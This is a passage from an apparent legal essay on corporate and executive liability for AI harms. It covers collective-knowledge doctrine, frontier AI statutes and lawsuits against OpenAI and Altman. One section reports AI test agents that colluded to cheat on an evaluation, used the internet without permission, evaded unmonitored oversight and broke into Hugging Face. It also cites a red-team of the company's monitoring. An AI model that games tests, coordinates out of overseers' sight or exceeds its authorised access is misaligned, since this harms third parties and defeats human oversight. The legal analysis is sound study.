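The case closest to the Pelham example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, but it didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". A federal appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments, so a company's knowledge is the total of what its employees know.

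Under this rule, Pelham knew all three facts, but it does not follow that it knew the model was unsafe. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The bank only had to apply a rule to a withdrawal, whereas Pelham had to work out what three facts about a complicated system implied. List and Pettit's deductive closure requires a rational group to accept whatever follows from what it already accepts, but it does not describe what groups actually know. The inference at Pelham is fairly short, so a court might be willing to make it, but the rule becomes less plausible as the reasoning gets longer.

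Knowledge alone was also not enough to convict the bank, because its crime had to be wilful. The judge didn't let the jury combine employees' innocent purposes into a guilty one, but the jury could find wilfulness in the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting duty. Pelham's careful record-keeping doesn't look like flagrant indifference.

Other courts have been less willing to combine what different employees knew. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government use collective knowledge to prove that a contractor, SAIC, had knowingly submitted false claims for payment. In England, Mr Justice Devlin held in *Armstrong v Strain* (1951) that combining two innocent states of mind can't produce a dishonest one.

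The idea has survived best where a law puts a safety duty on the company. After a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people, prosecutors charged its operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, but no individual. The judge let them rely on what employees collectively knew, and in 2016 a jury convicted the company of knowingly and wilfully breaking pipeline safety rules. The case shows that a company can be convicted under American law even if nobody in it is. Individual employees may still have been at fault, since prosecutors may have lacked the evidence to charge them.

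### Culture and systems

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995, prosecutors can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that it had a "corporate culture" that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes any attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company or in the relevant part of it. An employee, agent or officer must still have done the physical act.

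The Code's provision on negligence fits Pelham even better. A company can be negligent if its conduct is negligent when "viewed as a whole", which means adding together the conduct of any number of its people. Evidence of this can include a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons", which closely matches what went wrong with the three facts. But under the Code, conduct is criminally negligent only if it falls so far short of reasonable care that it deserves punishment. If competent reviewers had approved Pelham's system, a jury would probably acquit.

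Prosecutors have hardly ever used the culture provisions, so no leading case establishes how far they reach. Culture is hard to prove, and a large company can usually produce a handbook requiring everyone to obey the law.

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, has proposed a more precise idea that she calls "systems intentionality". A system is a way of getting something done. Bant argues that when a company adopts a system and keeps using it, the company intends what the system is set up to do and knows whatever it would have to know for the system to work. On this view, a court can infer the company's state of mind from its procedures without having to identify a manager who was at fault.

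The High Court of Australia considered a case of this kind in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A private college had stopped phoning new students to check that they wanted to enrol, and had stopped withdrawing those who never took part. The government kept paying their fees, and the students were left with the debts. The court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and some of the judges drew on Bant's theory. An executive was also liable, so the case is not an example of a company being liable when no individual is.

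The college's new system was obviously meant to keep the money coming in. The purpose of Pelham's system is less clear. Pelham checked abilities, tools and filters separately, so it intended to release models after separate checks, but that doesn't mean it intended or knew of the danger. The case against Pelham under this theory would be much stronger if it had dropped an earlier joint check to save time, or if it kept the same procedure after the attack.

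### Duties placed on the company itself

Some laws avoid the problem by putting the duty on the company from the start. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937), a miner was leaving the pit at the end of a shift when the haulage machinery started and crushed him. His employer argued that it had left safety to a qualified manager, as the law required. The House of Lords held that the duty to provide a safe system of work was the employer's own and that appointing a competent person did not discharge it.

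The 1997 Southall rail crash shows how much the choice of rule matters. A Great Western express with its automatic warning system out of action passed a red signal west of London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors couldn't identify a guilty person senior enough to count as the company. But Great Western was fined £1.5 million after pleading guilty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires every employer to protect the public from the risks of its business as far as reasonably practicable.

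Under the same act, an employee can fail without the company failing. In *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), a gas fitter left an appliance in a dangerous state. The Court of Appeal held that one careless act by an employee didn't rule out the defence that the employer had done everything reasonably practicable, such as training and supervising him properly. A duty of this sort therefore passes the breach test in both directions, because the company and the employee can each fail without the other failing.

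Product liability goes further, because it can make even a careful manufacturer pay damages. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit a man in the head. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone, and in 1969 the court extended this rule to injured bystanders. An injured patient could therefore have a claim against Pelham without having used its model, if a court accepts that the model is a product and was defective.

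American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems. It normally lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence wouldn't help Pelham, because anyone who had run the model with its tools could have discovered the danger. It makes no difference that the three employees had never shared what they knew with each other.

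| Rule | Is Pelham liable in the example? | Bearer | Content | Breach | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Identification, including senior managers | No | Passes in form, since the crime is the company's own | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Collective knowledge | Perhaps, if the offence requires only knowledge | Passes | Unclear, since staff may owe the same thing | Passes for knowledge, not for intent | Passes for knowledge, not for intent |
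| Australian culture and negligence provisions | Only if its systems were very poor | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, though almost untested |
| Systems intentionality | Probably not for a first failure | Passes | Passes | Might pass | Passes |
| Duties on the company itself | Probably | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Product liability's perfect score is weaker evidence that companies have duties of their own than it appears. The court in *Greenman* wanted manufacturers, not injured people, to bear the cost of defects. An individualist can accept this as insurance without accepting that the company did wrong. The health and safety duty is harder for an individualist to explain, because a company breaches it only by failing to do something it could reasonably have done. A conviction is therefore in effect a finding that the company should have acted differently, and the prosecutor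 doesn't have to identify which employee should have done so.

### When AI agents do the damage

These rules all developed to deal with harm that people cause, through their acts or the things they make. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would probably have been a crime if employees had done it. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

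METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so most of what outsiders know about the failure of oversight before the attack comes from OpenAI.

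OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a failure that looks a lot like Pelham's. The company used software to monitor its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the tests in question. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant. They fixed the immediate problem, and the tests resumed.

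The resemblance isn't exact, because an agent that gets onto the internet when it shouldn't is alarming on its own, and none of the three facts at Pelham was. Someone on the May team may have failed to pass on a warning, or may have passed it on to someone who ignored it. OpenAI's account doesn't settle this. Still, OpenAI's remedies are mostly organisational. They include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

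METR and Redwood later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July and found several new vulnerabilities (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affect its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

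Vicarious liability doesn't apply directly to the attack, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and so can't be an employee or commit a tort for which OpenAI would be liable. To hold OpenAI liable, a court would have to find that a human was careless or treat the agents' conduct as OpenAI's own. A Canadian tribunal took something like the second approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

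Since January 2026, a California statute has barred a similar defence. A defendant who developed or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, so the statute doesn't make OpenAI liable for everything its AI agents do.

It is harder to say what OpenAI knew. One agent's reasoning during the attack included the words "arguably unauthorized", and another agent called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and took no part. If employees had written these notes, a court that followed *Bank of New England* could have concluded that OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. The rule covers only what employees know, and no employee had read the notes. But the notes were in OpenAI's records, and the company found that the monitoring it had by late August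 would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had the information in roughly the way that Pelham had its three facts. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for Pelham, though, because OpenAI also had a tool that could have read the information and hadn't switched it on for these tests.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. It names no executive, although Californian law allows claims against executives who personally take part in an unfair practice. Florida, by contrast, had sued Altman personally in its own case over ChatGPT.

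Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own policies, "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August post, however, OpenAI says that its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face.

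OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

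The state relies on two laws, and neither requires it to prove that a particular person was at fault. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if no one meant to. Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties.

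Knowledge can still matter in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use before 1951 while knowing it was dangerous. Most of the people who approved the advertisements were presumably dead by the time of the trial. The court looked at company records, trade publications and industry discussions to decide what the companies had known. If the San Francisco court takes the same approach, Bonta could use OpenAI's published research and warnings to show what the company knew, without showing which manager had read them.

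The claim about deception comes closest to the example of the three employees. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI has since said that its monitoring of the models' reasoning didn't run on these tests. The employee who wrote the assurances may have believed them, and the engineers who knew about the gap may never have read them. In that case nobody lied, but the company still misled the public when it had the information to correct the assurances. Devlin's rule in *Armstrong v Strain* would prevent a finding of dishonesty on those facts, but a court could still find against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law.

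Bonta's references to "internal culture" matter less legally than they would in Australia, where a company's culture can itself count as its fault. Neither of the Californian laws makes a bad culture an element of the claim. Bonta seems to use it to explain why the attack was foreseeable, and to argue that OpenAI won't change unless a court makes it. He also has a practical reason to write about the company instead of named people. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so he may not know who decided what. Fifteen Republican attorneys general have separately demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, which could later identify individuals, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

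### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before Bonta, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want to halt further development. The practices they call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No defendant had filed a response when that article appeared on 13 November.

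The nonprofits rely only on the Unfair Competition Law. Under that law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to fight the practice. The nonprofits may be able to use that ruling, but they will have to show real costs, because alarm about the practice is not enough.

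They also sue only companies, seven in all, yet much of their evidence of what the companies know consists of remarks by chief executives. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". This is close to the reasoning in *Tesco*, where the mind of whoever directs the company counts as the company's mind.

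Some of these quotations are better evidence than others. The complaint uses a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI didn't exist until that December, so the post can't be OpenAI's statement, though it shows what its future chief executive believed. The nonprofits' stronger evidence is Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. On French's account of corporate decisions, a formal filing like this counts as the company's own statement, whereas an executive's remark in an interview may not.

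### Can a purely derivative view explain the suits?

Someone who thinks companies have only derivative duties can explain most of the nonprofits' suit. The suit alleges that the companies deliberately chose to build a technology their leaders have called dangerous. If that choice was wrong, the executives who made it did wrong, and "Anthropic's breach" can simply mean theirs. The nonprofits still have a good reason to sue the companies, because an order against a company binds it even after its chief executive leaves. Suing five developers together also weakens Anthropic's argument that a careful company gains nothing by stopping alone, at least with respect to the other four.

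The derivative view can explain much of California's suit too. One or more people made "OpenAI's decision" to test dangerous models with reduced safeguards. A bad internal culture may consist of what managers reward and what staff tolerate, and on Miller's account the people with authority over an organisation's rules have a duty to fix it. If the evidence shows that someone recognised the warnings and ignored them, the state can explain what went wrong without appealing to a separate duty of the company.

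But Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and the derivative view has much more trouble with the possibility that it missed them. Even if the trial shows that the May team, the staff on call in June and the leaders in July each acted reasonably on what they knew, a judge could still find that OpenAI had misled or endangered the public, and order the company to change. An individualist would have to treat that order as a safety measure, like an order to strengthen a dam that nobody built badly. That would explain an order to monitor every test, but it would less naturally explain the civil penalties the state also wants, which people usually understand as a response to wrongdoing.

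## Who must comply and who is punished

The nuisance and unfair competition laws behind California's suit apply to businesses of every kind. California, New York and the European Union also have laws specifically for companies that train the most powerful AI models. These laws put their safety duties on the developer, and none of them sets a fine for an executive or an engineer when the developer fails to meet them.

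### Three laws for developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission began enforcing them only in August 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

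| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main safety duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; don't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents, and a disclosure statement to file | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure |
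| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's penalty clause covers only "large" developers, those above the revenue threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must still report critical incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no penalty if it doesn't. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap. The act also rules out private lawsuits, so a hospital that Pelham's model attacked could not sue Pelham for breaking it.

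Lawmakers in both states had considered much larger penalties. A California Assembly analysis records that SB 53's maximum was once $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million.

Neither American law sets how safe a model must be. A large developer must write and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous abilities and how it reviews safeguards before a release. Pelham's missing test is therefore a violation if Pelham committed in its framework to test every model with its tools, but not if it committed to test only the bare model.

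Following a poor plan wouldn't be enough for Pelham to comply with the EU's rules, which require it to assess and reduce the actual risk. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how a company can meet these duties, the versions of a model to assess include those with different tools. If new tools materially change what a model can do, the company must finish a new assessment before customers get the tools.

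Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. The article doesn't specify whose intent or negligence counts. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator could fine a company without first tying the breach to an identified person or showing that management knew of it. If the court reads the AI Act in the same way, the Commission could fine Pelham without deciding whether the evaluator, the product lead or the chief executive was at fault. It would still have to show that a careful company would have run the test.

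### Duties only a company can perform

SB 53's main duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for the company's models. An engineer can test a model or call a regulator herself, but she can't comply with this duty on her own. If Pelham's evaluator published a safety framework on her personal website, it would be only her opinion. It would become Pelham's framework only if Pelham adopted it, and Pelham would implement it only if the people who train, test, secure and sell its models all followed it.

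Several smaller duties are also of this kind. A large developer must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. It must also keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years, though the person who redacted them may leave before then. New York also requires a disclosure statement and payment of a share of the regulator's costs. Under the Code of Practice, a company must decide who inside it is responsible for what, and an employee can do that for the whole company only if the company has given her the authority.

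These duties easily pass the bearer and enforcement tests. They also pass the content test on the strong reading, since neither state's law gives any employee a matching duty. On breach, Pelham could break the law even if everyone there did their job. For example, it might promise in its framework to jointly review tests and tools when nobody has the job of carrying out that review.

The developer doesn't have to be a company under these laws, though. New York's definition of a "person" includes individuals and even a "group of persons acting in concert". Such a group sounds like what Collins calls a coalition, and Collins thinks coalitions can't have duties. A billionaire who trained a model in his own name could be bound in the same way as Pelham. He would still need an organisation in order to comply, and that is what makes these duties corporate.

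An individualist can reply that the state wants certain documents and tests, and that an order to the company is only a convenient way to make its directors arrange them. This explains the filing duties well, but it is a weaker explanation of the duty not to mislead, because SB 53 exempts a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". As with OpenAI's assurances in California's suit, a press officer at Pelham could reasonably repeat a claim that another team's file contradicts. A court would then have to decide whether the statement could be reasonable for her but not for Pelham.

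### Giving the duty to somebody

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

The Code's eighth commitment, in the English text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, deals with the problem that sank Pelham. Signatories must "clearly define responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code divides the work into four roles and describes an arrangement that the regulator will presume to be good enough:

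1. *Oversight*: a committee of the board, or another independent body, watches over the whole process.
2. *Ownership*: the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates, and pass parts of the job down to managers under them.
3. *Support and monitoring*: an executive who runs neither research nor products is in charge of risk assessments.
4. *Assurance*: somebody such as a chief auditor checks whether the process works and tells the board.

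Pelham's product lead would work under the second role and its evaluator under the third. Separating them protects the evaluator from a boss who wants a quick release, but it also puts her further from the person who knows which tools customers will get, which was the original problem. The Code partly compensates by requiring the company to give people in these roles information, staff, money and computing power. A competent auditor in the fourth role would probably ask whether the tests covered the product on sale. An auditor who relied on orderly paperwork would not, and the committee above might then accept the auditor's conclusion.

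Under the Code, companies should also have a "healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acting on the reports it gets. This gives a regulator more guidance than Australia's prosecutors have had when they tried to prove a corporate culture.

If Pelham's head of risk assessment does the job badly, the Commission can fine Pelham but not the head of risk assessment. She is responsible to Pelham, which can dismiss her, promote her or change her role. New York requires a large developer to name three people to the regulator, but those people only have to receive the regulator's inquiries.

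### Named managers in British finance

Britain went much further with its banks. In 2013 a parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures on their watch by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Britain introduced the senior managers regime to stop this. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

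A bank must put a named person in charge of each important function, such as operations or risk, and a regulator must approve that person in advance. Each senior manager has a written statement of his responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can fine him or ban him from the industry. The regulator has to show that he didn't take the steps someone in his position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

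Regulators punished both TSB and one of its former executives over a failed computer upgrade that has a good deal in common with a premature model release. In April 2018 the bank moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform, which failed. Many people couldn't reach their money, and the bank didn't get back to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the platform, but he hadn't properly checked the basis for that assurance.

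The two fines punished separate failures. TSB was fined for the whole botched migration, and Abarca for not taking reasonable steps in the part he was responsible for. A similar regime at Pelham would have required someone to take formal responsibility for "the product as customers receive it", and that person could hardly have argued later that the tools were in a colleague's file.

It is hard to tell whether the regime has changed how bankers behave. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparison group of banks without the regime. Regulators have fined very few senior managers under it, which could mean that the threat of punishment deters misconduct, that managers have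 learned to keep good records, or that cases are hard to prove. The survey is decent evidence that people in banks now know who is responsible for what, but weak evidence that banks harm fewer customers. In 2025 the British government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, so it evidently thought at least some of the paperwork wasn't worthwhile.

### When executives are liable themselves

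No such regime covers AI companies, but their executives can be liable under older rules. An executive is personally liable for a company's tort if she took part in it, for instance by ordering or approving it, but not merely because of her position.

The Supreme Court of California applied this rule in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a woman in a Los Angeles housing complex asked for better lighting and then put up her own. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to remove it. She could switch off the new lights only by cutting power to her other outdoor lights, and on the first night without them someone attacked her in her home. The court let her sue both the association and the directors personally. It reasoned that directors owe outsiders the same care as anyone else, even when acting for a corporation. On this view, the individual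 and the company have separate duties, and the plaintiff must prove each.

A stricter rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from American criminal law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors found signs of rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Acme's president, John Park, who worked in Philadelphia, received a letter about the warehouse and left the matter to subordinates he trusted. When the inspectors returned, the rats were still there. Acme pleaded guilty, a jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Under the doctrine, an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, even if he didn't know about it. He has a defence if he was powerless to prevent it.

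The penalties can be much heavier than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for the owner and the chief operating officer of Quality Egg, whose eggs had given thousands of people salmonella. Prosecutors hadn't shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

Park's duty depended on Acme's. The statute forbade the adulteration of food, Acme held the food, and Park had to act because he was in a position to make Acme comply. Pelham's new manager had to write to the hospital for a similar reason. The law therefore includes cases in which a person's duty derives from the company's, as well as the more familiar cases in which the company answers for what its people did.

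The *Park* doctrine covers violations of certain public welfare laws, mainly on food, drugs and the environment. SB 53, RAISE and the EU AI Act have nothing like it. If a legislature added it, Pelham's chief executive would be at serious risk of conviction in the ordinary version of the story, because she could have ordered the joint test with one email. She might escape conviction in the version where competent reviewers had approved the procedure, but people in charge must show a great deal of foresight under *Park*, and she would be relying on a jury's sympathy.

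### The suits against Altman

Florida and Texas have sued Sam Altman along with OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and Altman. It alleges they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it could encourage suicide and violence, mislead users and make teenagers dependent on it.

Florida alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, chose which features went into production, and "personally pushed the rollout of ChatGPT-4o without sufficient safety review". The Raine family's lawsuit concerns the same launch. Altman's alleged personal role matters because a Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that a plaintiff suing an individual under the state's consumer protection law must allege that the individual took a direct part in the alleged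 conduct.

Of the ten counts, those for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance are against all the defendants, while the one for fraudulent misrepresentation is against OpenAI only. The negligence counts fit the participation rule best, if Florida can prove what it alleges about GPT-4o. The two product liability counts look weaker against Altman, because strict liability normally falls on whoever makes or sells a product, and he does neither in his own name. Much of the rest of the complaint describes what "Defendants" did without separating him from the companies, and a judge may well require more detail about his own conduct.

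The state wants damages, including punitive damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also wants orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. James Uthmeier, the attorney general, said that Altman and the company could owe "potentially up to billions of dollars", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. His office is separately conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University, Bond reported.

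Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October 2026. The suit has two counts, one under the state's consumer protection law and one under a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). The state alleges that the defendants misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and let children use it without adequate age checks. In *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, Smalley (2026) called the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual and noted that Attorney General Ken Paxton was then in a close Senate race.

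Texas law makes the personal claim easier to prove than it might seem. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held a home builder's salesman personally liable for misdescribing plots of land to buyers, even though he didn't know his statements were false. If Altman himself made misleading statements about ChatGPT to consumers, Texas may not need to prove that he knew they were misleading. Paxton has chosen to sue the chief executive, but the same rule could apply to a junior employee who repeated the company's claims to customers in good faith.

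Texas also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a requirement that a court-appointed expert approve OpenAI's new models. The approval requirement would change OpenAI's release decisions more than any fine, because it would let an outsider block a model that the chief executive can currently release without anyone else's consent.

OpenAI didn't immediately comment to the Associated Press on the Florida suit. In response to the Texas suit, a spokesperson said the company works closely with experts. OpenAI has given fuller answers in the private lawsuits, where it denies that it caused the deaths or had a duty to warn. Neither state's case has come to trial, and the allegations against OpenAI and Altman remain unproved.

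### How much is a maximum fine?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which equals about 79 seconds of that revenue. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation equals about four minutes. If the Commission can count the whole group's turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $12 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

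A flat cap on penalties takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies, which are the least able to build the most dangerous models. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. If California had kept the original $10 million maximum, it would have been 2% of that developer's annual revenue and about 0.0025% of Alphabet's.

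These fines are for a single violation, and a developer can commit many. The number of violations matters most under consumer protection laws. Florida's fine is only $10,000, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but 100,000 violations would bring it to $1 billion, and the state alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users there. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) points out that penalties of this kind can grow enormously for a mass-market product. Strangely, a law against misleading advertisements may therefore expose an AI developer to a larger penalty than a law against catastrophes.

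Whether a fine deters a violation depends on the chance of being caught as well as the size of the fine. Suppose Pelham has revenue of $2 billion and would earn an extra $20 million by skipping a month of tests, with a one-in-ten chance that a regulator finds out and proves it. Under SB 53, the expected fine is a tenth of $1 million, or $100,000, which is far less than the gain. The EU's maximum fine would be $60 million, but the expected fine is only $6 million, so Pelham would still profit by skipping the tests. If that chance rises to one in two, the expected EU fine is $30 million and Pelham does better to run the tests. The expected SB 53 fine is still only $500,000.

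### What makes companies comply

Evidence from other industries also suggests that detection matters a great deal. A 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson looked at California workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random. Injuries at these workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to similar workplaces that weren't inspected, and injury costs fell by 26%. The random selection makes this unusually good evidence. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled 58 studies of corporate crime and found little sign that new laws or punishments alone deterred companies. Regular inspections worked better, and a mixture of measures worked best.

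Fines can still work if companies believe more will follow. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found in 2005 that when a state fined one American paper mill for water pollution, violations at mills across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the drop came from mills that hadn't been fined but had concluded the regulator was serious.

Publicising violations may cost regulators even less. Johnson reported in 2020 that one press release about a workplace's safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. SB 53 makes little use of this effect. The state will publish anonymised yearly reports on safety incidents, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. A developer's name will become public only if the attorney general sues or someone else reveals it.

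A regulator also can't always rely on customers to punish a careless company. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues found in 2008 that when American companies were caught falsifying their accounts, the damage to their reputations cost them over seven times as much as all the legal penalties combined. In an earlier study of pollution, Karpoff and others found hardly any reputational loss beyond the legal penalties. A likely reason is that investors stop trusting a company that lied to them, whereas the people downstream of a factory were never its customers. The hospital that Pelham's model attacked wasn't a customer either, so Pelham's concern for its reputation may protect its paying users much better than the public.

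A very small fine may lead more people to break a rule. In one experiment, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents now thought of lateness as something they could buy. Parents aren't corporations, but a product lead choosing between a $1 million fine and a month's delay could easily start to see the fine as the price of avoiding the delay.

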